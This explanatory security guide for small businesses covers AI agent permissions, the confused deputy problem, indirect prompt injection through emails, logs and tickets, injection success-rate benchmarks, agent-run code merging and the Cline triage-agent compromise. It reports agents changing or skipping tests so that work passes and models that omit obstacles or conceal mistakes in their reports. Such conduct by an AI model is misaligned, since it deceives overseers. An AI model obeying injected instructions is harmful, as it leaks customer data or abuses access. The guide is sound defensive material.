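5. The log records that the administrator opened the payroll file.

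The file service applied its rules correctly, but it checked the assistant's account and had no information about the warehouse worker. Nobody needed to trick the model, and the worker may have asked in good faith. DSIT found that 73% of UK businesses restrict administrator rights, but an assistant like this one can give every employee the restricted access.

The problem is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, at the computing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the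 debugging notes overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own special permission, and could not specify which it was using. Adding exceptions to the rules broke legitimate programs or created new security holes, and the rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred to use a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The compiler could then write a user's notes only where the user was allowed to write. The equivalent for the shop's assistant is to request files with the employee's own permissions.

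Quarkslab's *Agentic AI the confused deputy problem* shows why rewording an agent's instructions is not enough to protect data. The security company built a mock medical assistant that could look up any patient's record, and it gave one patient's history to another who asked for it. With a stricter instruction, the assistant refused the same request but disclosed the record after reading a document with hidden text. Quarkslab then made the lookup tool compare the requested record with the logged-in patient, which blocked the disclosure even with the original weak instruction. The model was old, and a current one would probably resist the hidden text more often, but the tool's check does not depend on the model.

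Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) describes the same gap in Meta's support assistant, which could attach a new recovery email address to a user's account without any check that the person asking owned it. The article argues that a better model would have handed over the same accounts.

### A test of two working Slack agents

Beede presented *Confused Deputies in Slack* at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. It describes a month-long red-team exercise, or authorised simulated attack, on two agents that employees used through the workplace chat program Slack. Saturday helped with IT and security, and DevBot helped developers. Agents of this kind connect to systems such as email, GitHub and Zoom.

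The testers found the payroll problem in a live system: the agents acted through service accounts with excessive permissions when they should have used the permissions of the person asking. An agent also leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data in conversations with several participants. Using each person's own access is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to keep one person's data out of answers that others can read.

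The testers found that an agent still had access to GitHub after a user had disconnected it. A firm that removes an agent should therefore check whether the old connection still works, because the "disconnect" button may not have cancelled the token. The testers also used prompt injection to obtain part of a service account's credentials. An agent cannot disclose credentials if its runtime, the ordinary program that carries out its tool calls, keeps them where the model cannot read them.

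In the most serious finding, the testers got an agent to post a convincing phishing message in a channel that all staff could read. Employees may trust a message from the company's own assistant more than a stranger's email, so permission to post to everyone belongs in the inventory's "send" column. The exercise shows that these faults occur outside laboratories, but it covered only two agents, so it can't show how common they are.

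### Remedies and their costs

Each agent should have its own account, so that the firm can see which actions were the agent's and disable its access without locking out the owner. This takes some setup time and, on services that charge per user, another subscription. A separate account does not prevent the confused deputy problem if the agent has wide permissions and takes requests from everyone. An agent that runs a scheduled job can use its own permissions, while one that answers staff should be limited to what the person asking may see. Anthropic considers it unsettled whether agents in general should use their own permissions or those of the person asking, and expects a blend of the two.

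Narrow, short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do and for how long. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. But somebody has to set up automatic renewal, and if it fails on a Saturday, customers may wait until Monday for replies. A small firm that can't renew tokens automatically should start with those that can delete data or move money.

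Read-only access is easy to make the default, since many services offer it as a setting. The agent can investigate a fault or draft a change, but a person has to make the change, which takes staff time. Read-only access protects against damage much better than against leaks. An agent with read-only access to every invoice can still leak one if it can also send email.

The firm can also separate reading from acting. One agent reads incoming mail and fills in a form with the order number, the type of request and the amount. A second agent, which can issue refunds, sees only the form. The firm then has two agents to maintain, and the form may leave out an important detail. Anthropic warns against trusting a result more because it came from one of the firm's own agents. The form can contain a false amount, so the refund limits still have to apply. Even an agent with a modest reading job needs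 isolation, since the compromise of the coding tool Cline began with an agent that sorted bug reports.

The strongest remedy is a policy check in the runtime. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a runtime that treats each tool call as a proposal and applies permission rules before carrying it out, though they claim no formal guarantee of safety. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what such checks can cover, including which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, who the recipient is and how much data comes back. For a refund, the runtime could check that the payment goes to the card used for the order and stays within the daily limit.

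Having a second model approve actions is useful as an extra layer, but it is a poor substitute for a fixed rule such as a limit on refunds. Anthropic's model-based approver wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it allowed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far.

Policy checks need someone who can write and maintain them. A developer may add the refund rule in an hour, but an owner who rents an agent depends on what the vendor offers. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that the person setting an agent's policy may have no security expertise. Home-made checks can also fail. Anthropic's network filter allowed an agent to contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's, but did not check whose Anthropic account the agent was using. A malicious file led the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's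 account.

### Whether narrow permissions make agents useless

Agents are valuable largely because they handle cases nobody planned for, and nobody can list in advance the permissions those cases will require. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* acknowledges that an estimate of what a task needs may be too narrow as well as too broad. A coding agent that can't read the production logs may be no help when the checkout fails at night. Yang and colleagues designed every task so that a limited tool was sufficient, so their results don't answer this objection.

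Tight limits can let a firm give an agent more freedom. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox, an enclosed environment with restricted file and network access, the agent's requests for permission fell by 84%. It could work largely without interruption because a mistake inside the sandbox could do less harm. However, someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

The shop should first remove any stray tokens, because an agent that is refused access may look for another way in. A sensible next step is to start with narrow permissions and record every refusal for a month. If the support agent is repeatedly refused delivery records it needs, the owner can let it read them. For rare jobs, such as investigating a production fault, a developer can grant wider access for an hour.

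Coarse permissions are harder to fix, because a firm can't restrict an agent's access more finely than the vendor's settings allow. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that OAuth, a common standard for granting access without sharing a password, can issue short-lived tokens with limited scope, but not every service supports it. Many agent tools therefore need a long-lived key, and on some services that key covers the whole account. In the PocketOS case, for example, a coding agent used a hosting token to delete a company's production database.

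The firm can sometimes create its own boundary. If a hosting token covers a whole account, the firm can keep production in one account and the agent's test copy in another, though it will then pay two bills. If an accounts program offers no read-only access, someone can export the invoices each night for the agent to search, though the agent will miss anything entered that day. A developer can also write a small program that holds the powerful key and accepts only a few kinds of request, such as "look up this order". This works only if the agent can't reach the key any other way, and the program itself needs testing and upkeep. If none of these is practical, the agent can prepare the change and a person can log in and make it.

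## Untrusted input: who can put words in front of the agent

An agent's permissions limit the harm it can do, but the text it reads influences which permissions it uses. In a small firm, people outside the business write much of that text. Untrusted input is any text or file the agent reads that someone outside the firm could have written or altered. Nearly all of it is harmless (a question about a late parcel, for example), and a support agent would be useless without it. But the agent can't reliably recognise the rare message written to take control of it.

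### One channel for data and instructions

When a customer types a name into the shop's website, the website sends it to the database as data, separately from any commands. The database therefore stores the name without running it, even if it looks like a command.

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). The program that runs the agent joins the owner's instructions, the customer's email and the order record into that sequence, and the model works out what to write next from all of it. *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) reprints the programmer and blogger Simon Willison's explanation that "everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". The program can mark where the email begins and ends, and developers train models to give the owner's instructions more weight than anything between the marks.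 The training makes the model very likely to do this but doesn't guarantee it, so some emails can still get the model to treat their contents as orders.

Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, calls prompt injection "indirect" when the attacker's instructions sit in something the agent retrieves, such as a document, a ticket or a web page. In Anthropic's example, an email contains hidden text asking for a month of internal messages. When the user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker doesn't have to pick a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

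The owner can't solve this by telling the agent to ignore every instruction in an email, because the shop wants it to follow some of them, such as "Please send my parcel to my office instead." The wording alone seldom shows whether the writer is entitled to what they ask for. If they aren't, the request is an attack, and an agent that complies is a confused deputy.

### Drawing the trust boundary

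An agent's most important trust boundary separates text that only the firm can write from text that somebody else could have written. To draw it, the owner lists every source the agent reads and identifies who outside the firm could write or change any part of it. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, similarly recommends mapping every data source, model and tool in the workflow before classifying the risk of each.

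Firms often mistake a source for their own because it sits in their own software.

| Source | Why it looks internal | Who outside the firm can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | They have the firm's own ticket numbers | Anyone who knows the support address |
| Order notes | They sit in the shop's database beside the prices | Anyone who places an order |
| Calendar invitations | They appear among staff meetings | Anyone who can email an employee, if the calendar adds invitations automatically |
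| Error logs | The firm's own program writes them | Any visitor whose typing or page request ends up in an error message |
| The firm's web pages | They are on its own domain | Anyone who can post a comment or review |
| Supplier price lists | They come from a known partner | The supplier's staff, or whoever has taken over the supplier's mailbox |
| The agent's memory | The agent wrote it | Whoever wrote the material the agent was taking notes on |

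Error logs deserve the most attention because the agents that read them tend to have the most authority. If a visitor types a sentence into the checkout's postcode box, the firm's software rejects it and records it with the error so that a developer can see what went wrong. An agent watching the logs then reads the sentence, perhaps while holding a token that can change production. The visitor doesn't need an account to do this. Monitoring data has the same weakness wherever it includes names, web addresses or search terms that visitors supplied.

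The firm could have its logging program omit whatever visitors typed and pass the agent only the error type, the time and the line of code that failed. Some faults are impossible to diagnose without the original input, so a developer may need to look at it separately. The agent that reads logs is also a good candidate for read-only access.

Moving text does not make it trustworthy. When a colleague forwards a customer's email, the text is still the customer's, and a summary of it may preserve any instruction it contained. The Cline compromise began with text in a bug report, which a development team might also think of as its own.

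*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested six routes by which hostile text can reach an agent: the user's own message, uploaded files, web pages, add-on skills, memory and outside tool services. A tool service can carry an attack in its results or in its description of what the tool does. The owner's list of untrusted inputs should therefore include plug-ins and templates as well as documents.

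The firm can check the list with a harmless test. Someone uses a personal email address to place an order, send an invitation and post a review, putting a different nonsense word in each. If one of those words appears in the record of what the agent read, the source it came from is untrusted.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The third capability can be hard to spot, because even an agent that only fetches web pages can leak data by including it in a web address, which the website's owner can see.

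Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, either a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Property C covers more than Willison's third capability. For example, an agent that reads order notes and can cancel orders, but can't send anything out, falls outside the trifecta because it can't leak data. A hostile note might still get it to cancel other customers' orders, a risk the Rule of Two covers.

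A support agent that reads the inbox, looks up orders and replies has all three properties under either scheme. The shop could remove A by accepting mail only from trusted senders. That would defeat the purpose of a public support address, but it might work for a separate address for a few wholesalers. Without B, the agent would have no access to customer records and could answer only general questions about delivery times or returns. Without C, it could only draft replies for a person to send.

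Both schemes can be too strict. Suppose the shop replaces the agent's general tools with two narrow ones. One returns orders only for the address that sent the email, and the other replies only to that address. The agent still reads untrusted text, sees private data and sends messages, but a stranger who takes control of it can obtain only their own orders, unless they can pose as another customer. These restrictions might qualify as Meta's "reliable means of validation", though Meta does not define the phrase.

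The schemes are too lax about harm to the firm's reputation. Meta expects an injection to have no meaningful effect on an agent without sensitive data, and gives the example of an agent in a test environment. But a support agent with no access to customer records can still promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer. If it can email any address, a stranger could give it a list of addresses and have it send them a fraudulent link from the shop's real account. Beede's testers got a Slack agent to post a phishing message to staff in much the same way.

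Counting properties session by session can also miss an attack. One session might read an email and save a note, and a second might open the customer database and act on the note. Each session has only two of the properties, but a stranger's email could still influence what the agent does. Meta advises designers to break the whole path from the email to the action. It also warns that the rule does not protect against excessive permissions or an agent's own mistakes, such as sending the wrong café's invoice.

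### How often injection succeeds

A published attack success rate means little without the number of attempts and a description of the attacker's method. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, takes its attacks from public competitions and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often attackers compromised each model within 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

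*FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, plants attacks in long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It labels its results "k=5", which usually means five attempts.

Anthropic reported two tests in its September 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1. The first used 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its competitions because they worked on several models. The second used Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the same scenarios against newer Claude models.

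| Test | Model | Attempts | How the attacker worked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan tracker, in iAfrica | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | Attacks from competitions | 2.3% |
| Gray Swan tracker, in Fakti.bg | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 15 | Attacks from competitions | 64.7% |
| Gray Swan tracker, in iAfrica | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | Attacks from competitions | 94.3% |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 4 Carbon | k=5 | Attacks planted in business tasks | 2.4% |
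| PromptArmor | GPT-6 Astra | k=5 | Attacks planted in business tasks | 7.6% |
| PromptArmor | Claude Fable 5.2 | k=5 | Attacks planted in business tasks | 10.0% |
| PromptArmor | Kimi K3.1 Pro | k=5 | Attacks planted in business tasks | 50.0% |
| Anthropic, competition attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1, then 15 | Fixed attacks | 0.1%, then 1.0% |
| Anthropic, Shade | Claude Fable 5.1 with filters | 200 per scenario | Trained on the same scenarios, then fixed | 18 of 40 scenarios |

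A firm whose vendor has built its agent on a weak model may face twenty or thirty times the risk of a firm using the best one, and it may not know which model it has. PromptArmor's margins of error are about two to four percentage points for the leading models, so the order among them is uncertain.

The strength of the attacker matters just as much. When Anthropic used the competition attacks in coding scenarios, only 0.3% succeeded within 15 attempts. Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of its 40 coding scenarios with Anthropic's injection filters off, and in 18 with them on. The scenarios differed, but the gap supports Anthropic's warning that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Shade had adapted to older models but not to Fable 5.1 itself. On the other hand, Anthropic considers the test harsher than real life, because real attackers usually don't know the set-up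 they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt.

Results also depend on whether the agent uses ordinary tools or operates a computer through the screen. Fable 5.1 resisted all the competition attacks in scenarios where it used ordinary tools, which is closest to what a support agent does, but 4.1% succeeded within 15 attempts when it operated a computer through the screen. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar split in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that it resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but that attackers who controlled what it saw on a screen succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time. A firm therefore takes on more risk if it has its agent click through a website because the service offers no other connection.

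The same model can also behave differently in another vendor's agent. Zhou and colleagues ran five models in four agent programs, and safety varied with the combination of model and program. Agents did something unsafe, or tried to, in 68.0% of 6,560 runs, even though the attacker had only one fixed attempt. The rate is high partly because the researchers wrote each attack to fit the task and added no defences. It also includes runs where the hostile text was in the user's own message, and the models date from earlier in 2026.

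### What a hundred emails can do

The earlier estimate for 300 attempts is based on the assumption that every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, so the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. On that assumption, if each email has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred emails succeeds is about 10%.

Measured success rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in November 2025 that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The formula predicts 38% and 99% for the last two. Attacks probably work easily in some situations and almost never in others, so extra attempts mostly succeed where the agent was already weak.

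The Shade results show the same pattern. With filters on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If those successes had been spread evenly, 200 attempts on each scenario would have broken about 98% of them, but 22 of the 40 resisted every attempt. A firm can't tell from a published average whether its own workflow is more like the 22 that held or the 18 that didn't, but an attacker can find out by sending a few hundred emails.

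When an agent replies to messages, an attacker can also learn from each reply and try again. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models in conversations of several turns. The attack success rate for Claude models rose from low single digits with one message to between 11% and 16% over several turns, and the rate for GPT-5.4 rose to nearly 25%. A few models resisted attacks better over several turns than on one. The attackers were users trying to get forbidden answers, so the rates don't apply directly to injected documents, but a support thread gives a stranger a similar chance to rephrase. The shop can limit those chances by passing a thread to a person after two or three automated replies.

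A small firm may not be able to rely on detection. Repeated attempts are risky for an attacker only if somebody notices them, and at a firm of twelve people the agent's log may go unread until a customer complains. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the agent completed its assigned task in 97% of the unsafe runs, so the owner would have seen a finished report or a polite reply and no sign that anything else had happened.

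### Lowering the rate and limiting the result

Some defences make an injection less likely to succeed. Developers train models on attacks, and increasingly they train other models to produce those attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that improves through self-play, which OpenAI uses to find weaknesses before release. Vendors also add filters. Anthropic checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and in its coding agent the model-based approver can block dangerous calls before they run, so an attack has to get past both. With the filter on tool results turned on, Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26% of attempts to 2.05%. A small firm gets these defences with its subscription and has nothing to maintain.

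Other defences assume that an injection will sometimes succeed and restrict what it can achieve.

One such design is the pair of agents described earlier, in which one reads the email and the other acts on a form. To contain an injection, the reading agent should have no tools and no access to customer records, and it should choose the type of request from a fixed list so an attacker can't add a new kind of action. An ordinary program should check that the order belongs to the sender before passing the form to the second agent. The form must not have a free-text box, such as "summary of the problem", because the reading agent could copy the attacker's instructions into it.

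The reading model could draft the reply with blanks for the order details. The program would then fill in the blanks and send the reply only to the address on the order.

Another option is a fixed plan, in which the agent or a programmer sets the steps before the agent reads any outside text. For late parcels, the agent might fetch the list, look up each customer and send a standard apology. Malicious text in a delivery note could not add a refund to that plan. It might still change a value within a step, so the recipient's address should come from the customer record, not the note. Fixed plans suit repetitive jobs but work badly for investigating a fault, where each finding determines the next step.

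Meta also describes a one-way switch for jobs that need both the web and private data. The agent does its web research first, without access to internal systems, and loses its ability to communicate outside before it gains that access. The shop could use this to check a new wholesale customer's website before comparing what the agent finds with past orders. Content from the website could still distort the agent's conclusion, but the agent could no longer send the orders outside the shop.

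An allow-list names the recipients, websites or tools an agent may use and blocks everything else. Meta's example is a travel assistant that may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, so it can't construct an address with private data in it. Data can still leak through a destination on the list, as it did through Anthropic's network filter.

Sandboxes work on the same principle. Sophos, a security company, describes a tool called nono for agents that run on a developer's own machine. It blocks sensitive files and keeps credentials from the agent, using limits the model cannot override. The popular agent program OpenClaw can run each session's tool calls in a separate container, but the user has to turn this on, and the boundary is imperfect, according to its documentation. Neither would do much for a support agent whose most dangerous tool is email, because the agent already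 has permission to send it.

### Whether a robust model is enough

The case for relying on the model has become stronger. In November 2025, a third of strong attacks succeeded against the best available model within ten attempts. By September 2026, Anthropic reported a figure of 0.7% within ten attempts for Fable 5.1. The attacks changed between the two tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but OpenAI also found that the commonly used tests had become too easy for its latest models. The employee who used to answer the email could also be fooled. A robust model protects every route into the firm, including the ones the owner forgot to list, while a separate reader protects only the workflow it was built for. Most small firms can't build a separate reader.

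A firm that relies on the model alone to resist this depends on something it neither controls nor sees. Its vendor can switch to a cheaper model overnight. Newer and more capable models aren't always safer. Without filters, Shade broke 31 of 40 scenarios with Fable 5.1 but only 7 with Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model. Attackers are also improving. iAfrica quotes Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warning that they now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. An email that works against one firm may also work against many others that rent the same agent.

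The comparison with an employee also has limits. A clerk who falls for one fraudulent email may be more suspicious of the next, and can't forward ten thousand records in a morning without somebody noticing. An agent often handles each message with no memory of earlier ones, and it works as fast as its tools allow.

How much this matters depends on what the agent is allowed to do. The owner can imagine that a stranger has chosen the agent's next tool call and ask how much it could harm the business. If the worst result is one silly reply to the person who wrote in, a good model with its vendor's filters is probably enough. If the stranger could issue refunds, read every customer's orders or change production systems, the business should restrict those actions outside the model, even if the model has never failed a test.

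## Agents that merge code

When a firm's hosting platform deploys every merge automatically, the merge is the last chance to stop a bad change, whether the agent made a mistake or an outsider took control of it.

### Four jobs around one repository

The online shop could give agents four jobs around its code, and each job needs different permissions:

- A writing agent edits a copy of the code, known as a branch, and opens a pull request. It needs to change its own branches and nothing else.
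- A reviewing agent reads a pull request and comments on it. It needs to read the code and post comments.
- A merging agent brings a finished change into the main branch, so it needs permission to change the official version.
- A triage agent sorts incoming issues, the bug reports and requests that people file against a repository. It needs to read the code and label or answer issues.

Firms often combine these jobs by subscribing to one product that writes, reviews and merges code with a single access token. The triage agent never edits code, but on a public repository it constantly reads text from strangers, so it is more dangerous than it looks.

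### When a merge is also a release

When merged code deploys automatically, it runs with access to everything the live program can reach, such as the customer database and the payment service key. Allowing an agent to merge is therefore a security decision, and an owner who does so may unintentionally give the agent the equivalent of the production password.

Code can also run before the merge. Many pipelines test a pull request as soon as it opens by running its code on a build machine. If that machine holds a password, harmful code can read the password before anyone has reviewed the pull request.

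The file that defines the pipeline usually sits in the same repository as the code. A one-line edit to that file can switch off a test or pass a secret to a new job, so the edit deserves more attention than a 300-line change to page layout. The shop can turn off automatic deployment and have a developer start each release, but urgent fixes then have to wait for that developer.

### Wrong code and weakened tests

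Suppose the shop asks an agent to fix the tax rounding. A customer buys ten items at $1.99 each, with 8% tax. Rounding the tax on each item gives $1.60, while rounding once on the total gives $1.59. The shop's accountant rounds on the total, but nobody told the agent, and the only test checks a single item. The agent rounds the tax on each item, and the test passes.

The code is wrong because the request and the test both left out the same rule. The first sign may be a one-cent difference between the shop's invoices and its accounts. A developer could catch the error earlier by running the new code on last month's real invoices and comparing the totals. The developer should choose those invoices before the agent starts, so that the agent's interpretation of the rule doesn't influence the choice.

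If the shop has a test that expects $1.59, an agent trying to get the tests to pass may change the expected figure to $1.60, delete the test or mark it to be skipped. Warning signs are a pull request that edits code and its tests together, or a drop in the number of tests that ran. Genuine changes in behaviour often need new tests, so banning such edits would be too strict. The shop can instead require a named developer to approve any change to the tests that cover money, logins or deletion. The pipeline can also run the old tests against the new code to show the developer which expectations changed.

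### Approvals that prove little

When the same model writes and reviews a change, both agents may misunderstand the task in the same way. A reviewing agent that also assumes tax applies to each item will find nothing wrong with $1.60. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, note that review bots often check code from the same provider. The shop should suspect a reviewing agent that approves nearly everything and mostly restates the description of the change. A model from another vendor may notice different faults, especially if it sees the original request and the code but not the writing agent's explanation. Different models can still share a mistake, so the platform should not count any agent's approval towards the approvals a merge requires.

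A human approval can also go out of date. A developer approves the tax fix at 4 p.m., a reviewing agent suggests a tidier layout, and the writing agent adds more code at 4:10. Unless the platform cancels the old approval, the merge includes code no person has read. The problem is visible in the pull request's history, where the last edit is later than the approval. Code hosting platforms commonly have a setting that cancels approvals when new code arrives. The developer then has to look again, which is usually quick if the platform shows only what changed.

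### Packages and secrets

Most programs depend on packages, which are code that other people publish. A model may invent a plausible package name, and an attacker can publish harmful code under that name. A real package may also be compromised. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the Nx incident of August 2025, in which malicious packages started the AI coding agents on developers' machines with their permission checks turned off. The packages then used the agents to find and steal credentials.

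A new entry in the list of packages is a warning sign, especially if the package is a few days old or has few users. The shop can let the agent use packages that are already on the list and require a developer to approve additions. It can also wait several days before accepting a new version, since other users often discover a bad release within hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception.

Secrets leak from build systems when a firm gives every job the same credentials. A test job with the hosting token can expose it through a harmful package, or through an agent that prints all the job's settings while investigating an error. The token may then appear in the build log, though a theft often leaves no visible sign until someone uses the token. The firm should give the token only to the job that deploys, and give no secrets to jobs that run unapproved code. If a secret leaks, the firm has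 to replace it and check that the old one no longer works.

### Reports that leave out what failed

An agent usually ends its work with a summary, which a busy developer may read more carefully than the code. Suppose the agent fixing the tax calculation cannot reach the test database. It skips twelve invoice tests and writes "all tests pass", which is true only of the tests that ran.

More capable models do not always report their work more completely. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The shop's unreachable test database would be such an obstacle.

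OpenAI had found related problems earlier in the year. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the company called off GPT-6.1 Astra after finding it less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, relaying Axios, describes models that concealed mistakes and made up missing historical data during training for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those incidents happened inside OpenAI, so they don't show how often a coding agent will mislead a small business owner. But the November result gives businesses a reason to recheck their workflows after every model upgrade.

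The best control is a report generated by the build pipeline instead of the agent. The report can list how many tests passed, failed or were skipped, which files changed and which packages are new. The pipeline can also block the merge if any required test did not run. The business should still ask the agent what it could not do, because the answer may save time, but should use the pipeline's report to decide whether to merge the change.

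### How often agent-written code needs fixing

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The study followed merged changes from five coding agents in popular open-source projects and looked for later fixes, merged within 30 days, that edited at least one of the same files. People and a language model then judged whether each fix repaired the specific change. Over the same period, 3.68% of 2,012 agent merges needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human merges. Within the same repository, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (margin of error 1.10 to 2.39).

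A firm with 100 merges a month might therefore expect roughly four such fixes for agent-written code and two for human code. Half of the fixes arrived within a week, so the week after a merge is a good time to watch for complaints. A merge with ten times as many commits (separate saved edits) had about six times the odds of needing a fix. The firm could review a pull request more closely when the agent has revised it many times.

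These rates count repairs, so they miss defects that nobody has noticed. A small firm's private code has far fewer users looking for faults than a popular open-source project, so more of its defects may go unnoticed. But the data end in July 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. The ratio of the agents' rate to the human rate is probably more useful than either percentage, though it may have changed too.

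When an agent's merge needed a fix, the same agent wrote that fix 69.6% of the time. This is convenient for a firm with two developers, but an agent that misunderstood a tax rule may misunderstand it again, so its fix needs the same checks as the original change.

### How well reviewers catch the faults

Many agent-written changes reach the main branch with little human attention. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes research in which people who did take part often steered the agent instead of checking its code independently. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. An agent that saves a developer time writing code may therefore add to the time a colleague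 spends reviewing it.

Rejection rates are a poor guide to how many faults reviewers find, because a pull request can be rejected without a reviewer finding one. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises hand-labelled data in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicate work, and failing builds or tests. Another study it cites found that most rejected agent changes were closed without a comment on any line of code.

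The evidence on AI reviewers has a similar weakness. Chowdhury and colleagues compared pull requests that received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by bots and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Among 98 bot-reviewed changes that closed without merging, 60.2% had mostly irrelevant comments, judging by whether the comments contained keywords for serious problems. The keyword method can miss a useful comment, and a change that attracts no human reviewer may be one that nobody wanted. The study also cites an analysis in which developers acted on 60% of human comments but between 0.9% and 19.2% of bot comments.

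None of these figures measures the catch rate, which is the share of real defects a reviewer finds. The shop can estimate its reviewing agent's catch rate by reintroducing ten old bugs from the repository's history in practice pull requests that nobody can merge. If the agent finds seven, its true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, but it would be useful to know which bugs it missed. If it missed all three bugs that involved money, a developer should read every change to the checkout.

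Chowdhury and colleagues recommend using review bots for narrow checks, such as finding security flaws, and requiring a person's approval before merging. The merge rates they report don't prove that people catch more defects than bots do. A stronger reason for the shop to have a human reviewer is that a developer may know the accountant's tax rule even when neither the code nor the request mentions it.

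### The Cline compromise

Cline is a coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, the company behind it added a triage agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to its public GitHub repository. According to *Post-mortem*, the company's own account (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the triage agent by opening an issue. The agent could run commands on the build machine, so a stranger could use prompt injection to run commands there too.

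The triage job could read the code but not change it, and it held no publishing credentials. However, GitHub lets jobs on a repository's main branch share a cache, a store of files that saves time on later builds. Cline's nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing new versions, loaded packages from that cache. Someone who controlled the triage job could alter the stored files, and the release job would then run them with its own permissions. Neither job had permission to control the other, so a list of permissions would not have revealed the connection.

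Anyone who obtained the credentials for Cline's nightly test releases could also publish ordinary releases of its command-line program and its extension for the VS Code editor. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* that two extension marketplaces tied their tokens to a publisher, not to a single product. The token for npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, covered one package, but Cline used that package for both nightly and ordinary releases. The nightly credentials could not be used to publish the version for JetBrains editors, which had separate credentials.

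Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email. Khan then sent another email, a message to the chief executive and a final email on 7 February, which produced only a ticket number. After 39 days without a proper answer, Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

Cline deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold credentials that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token.

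At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later, at 11:23 a.m. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

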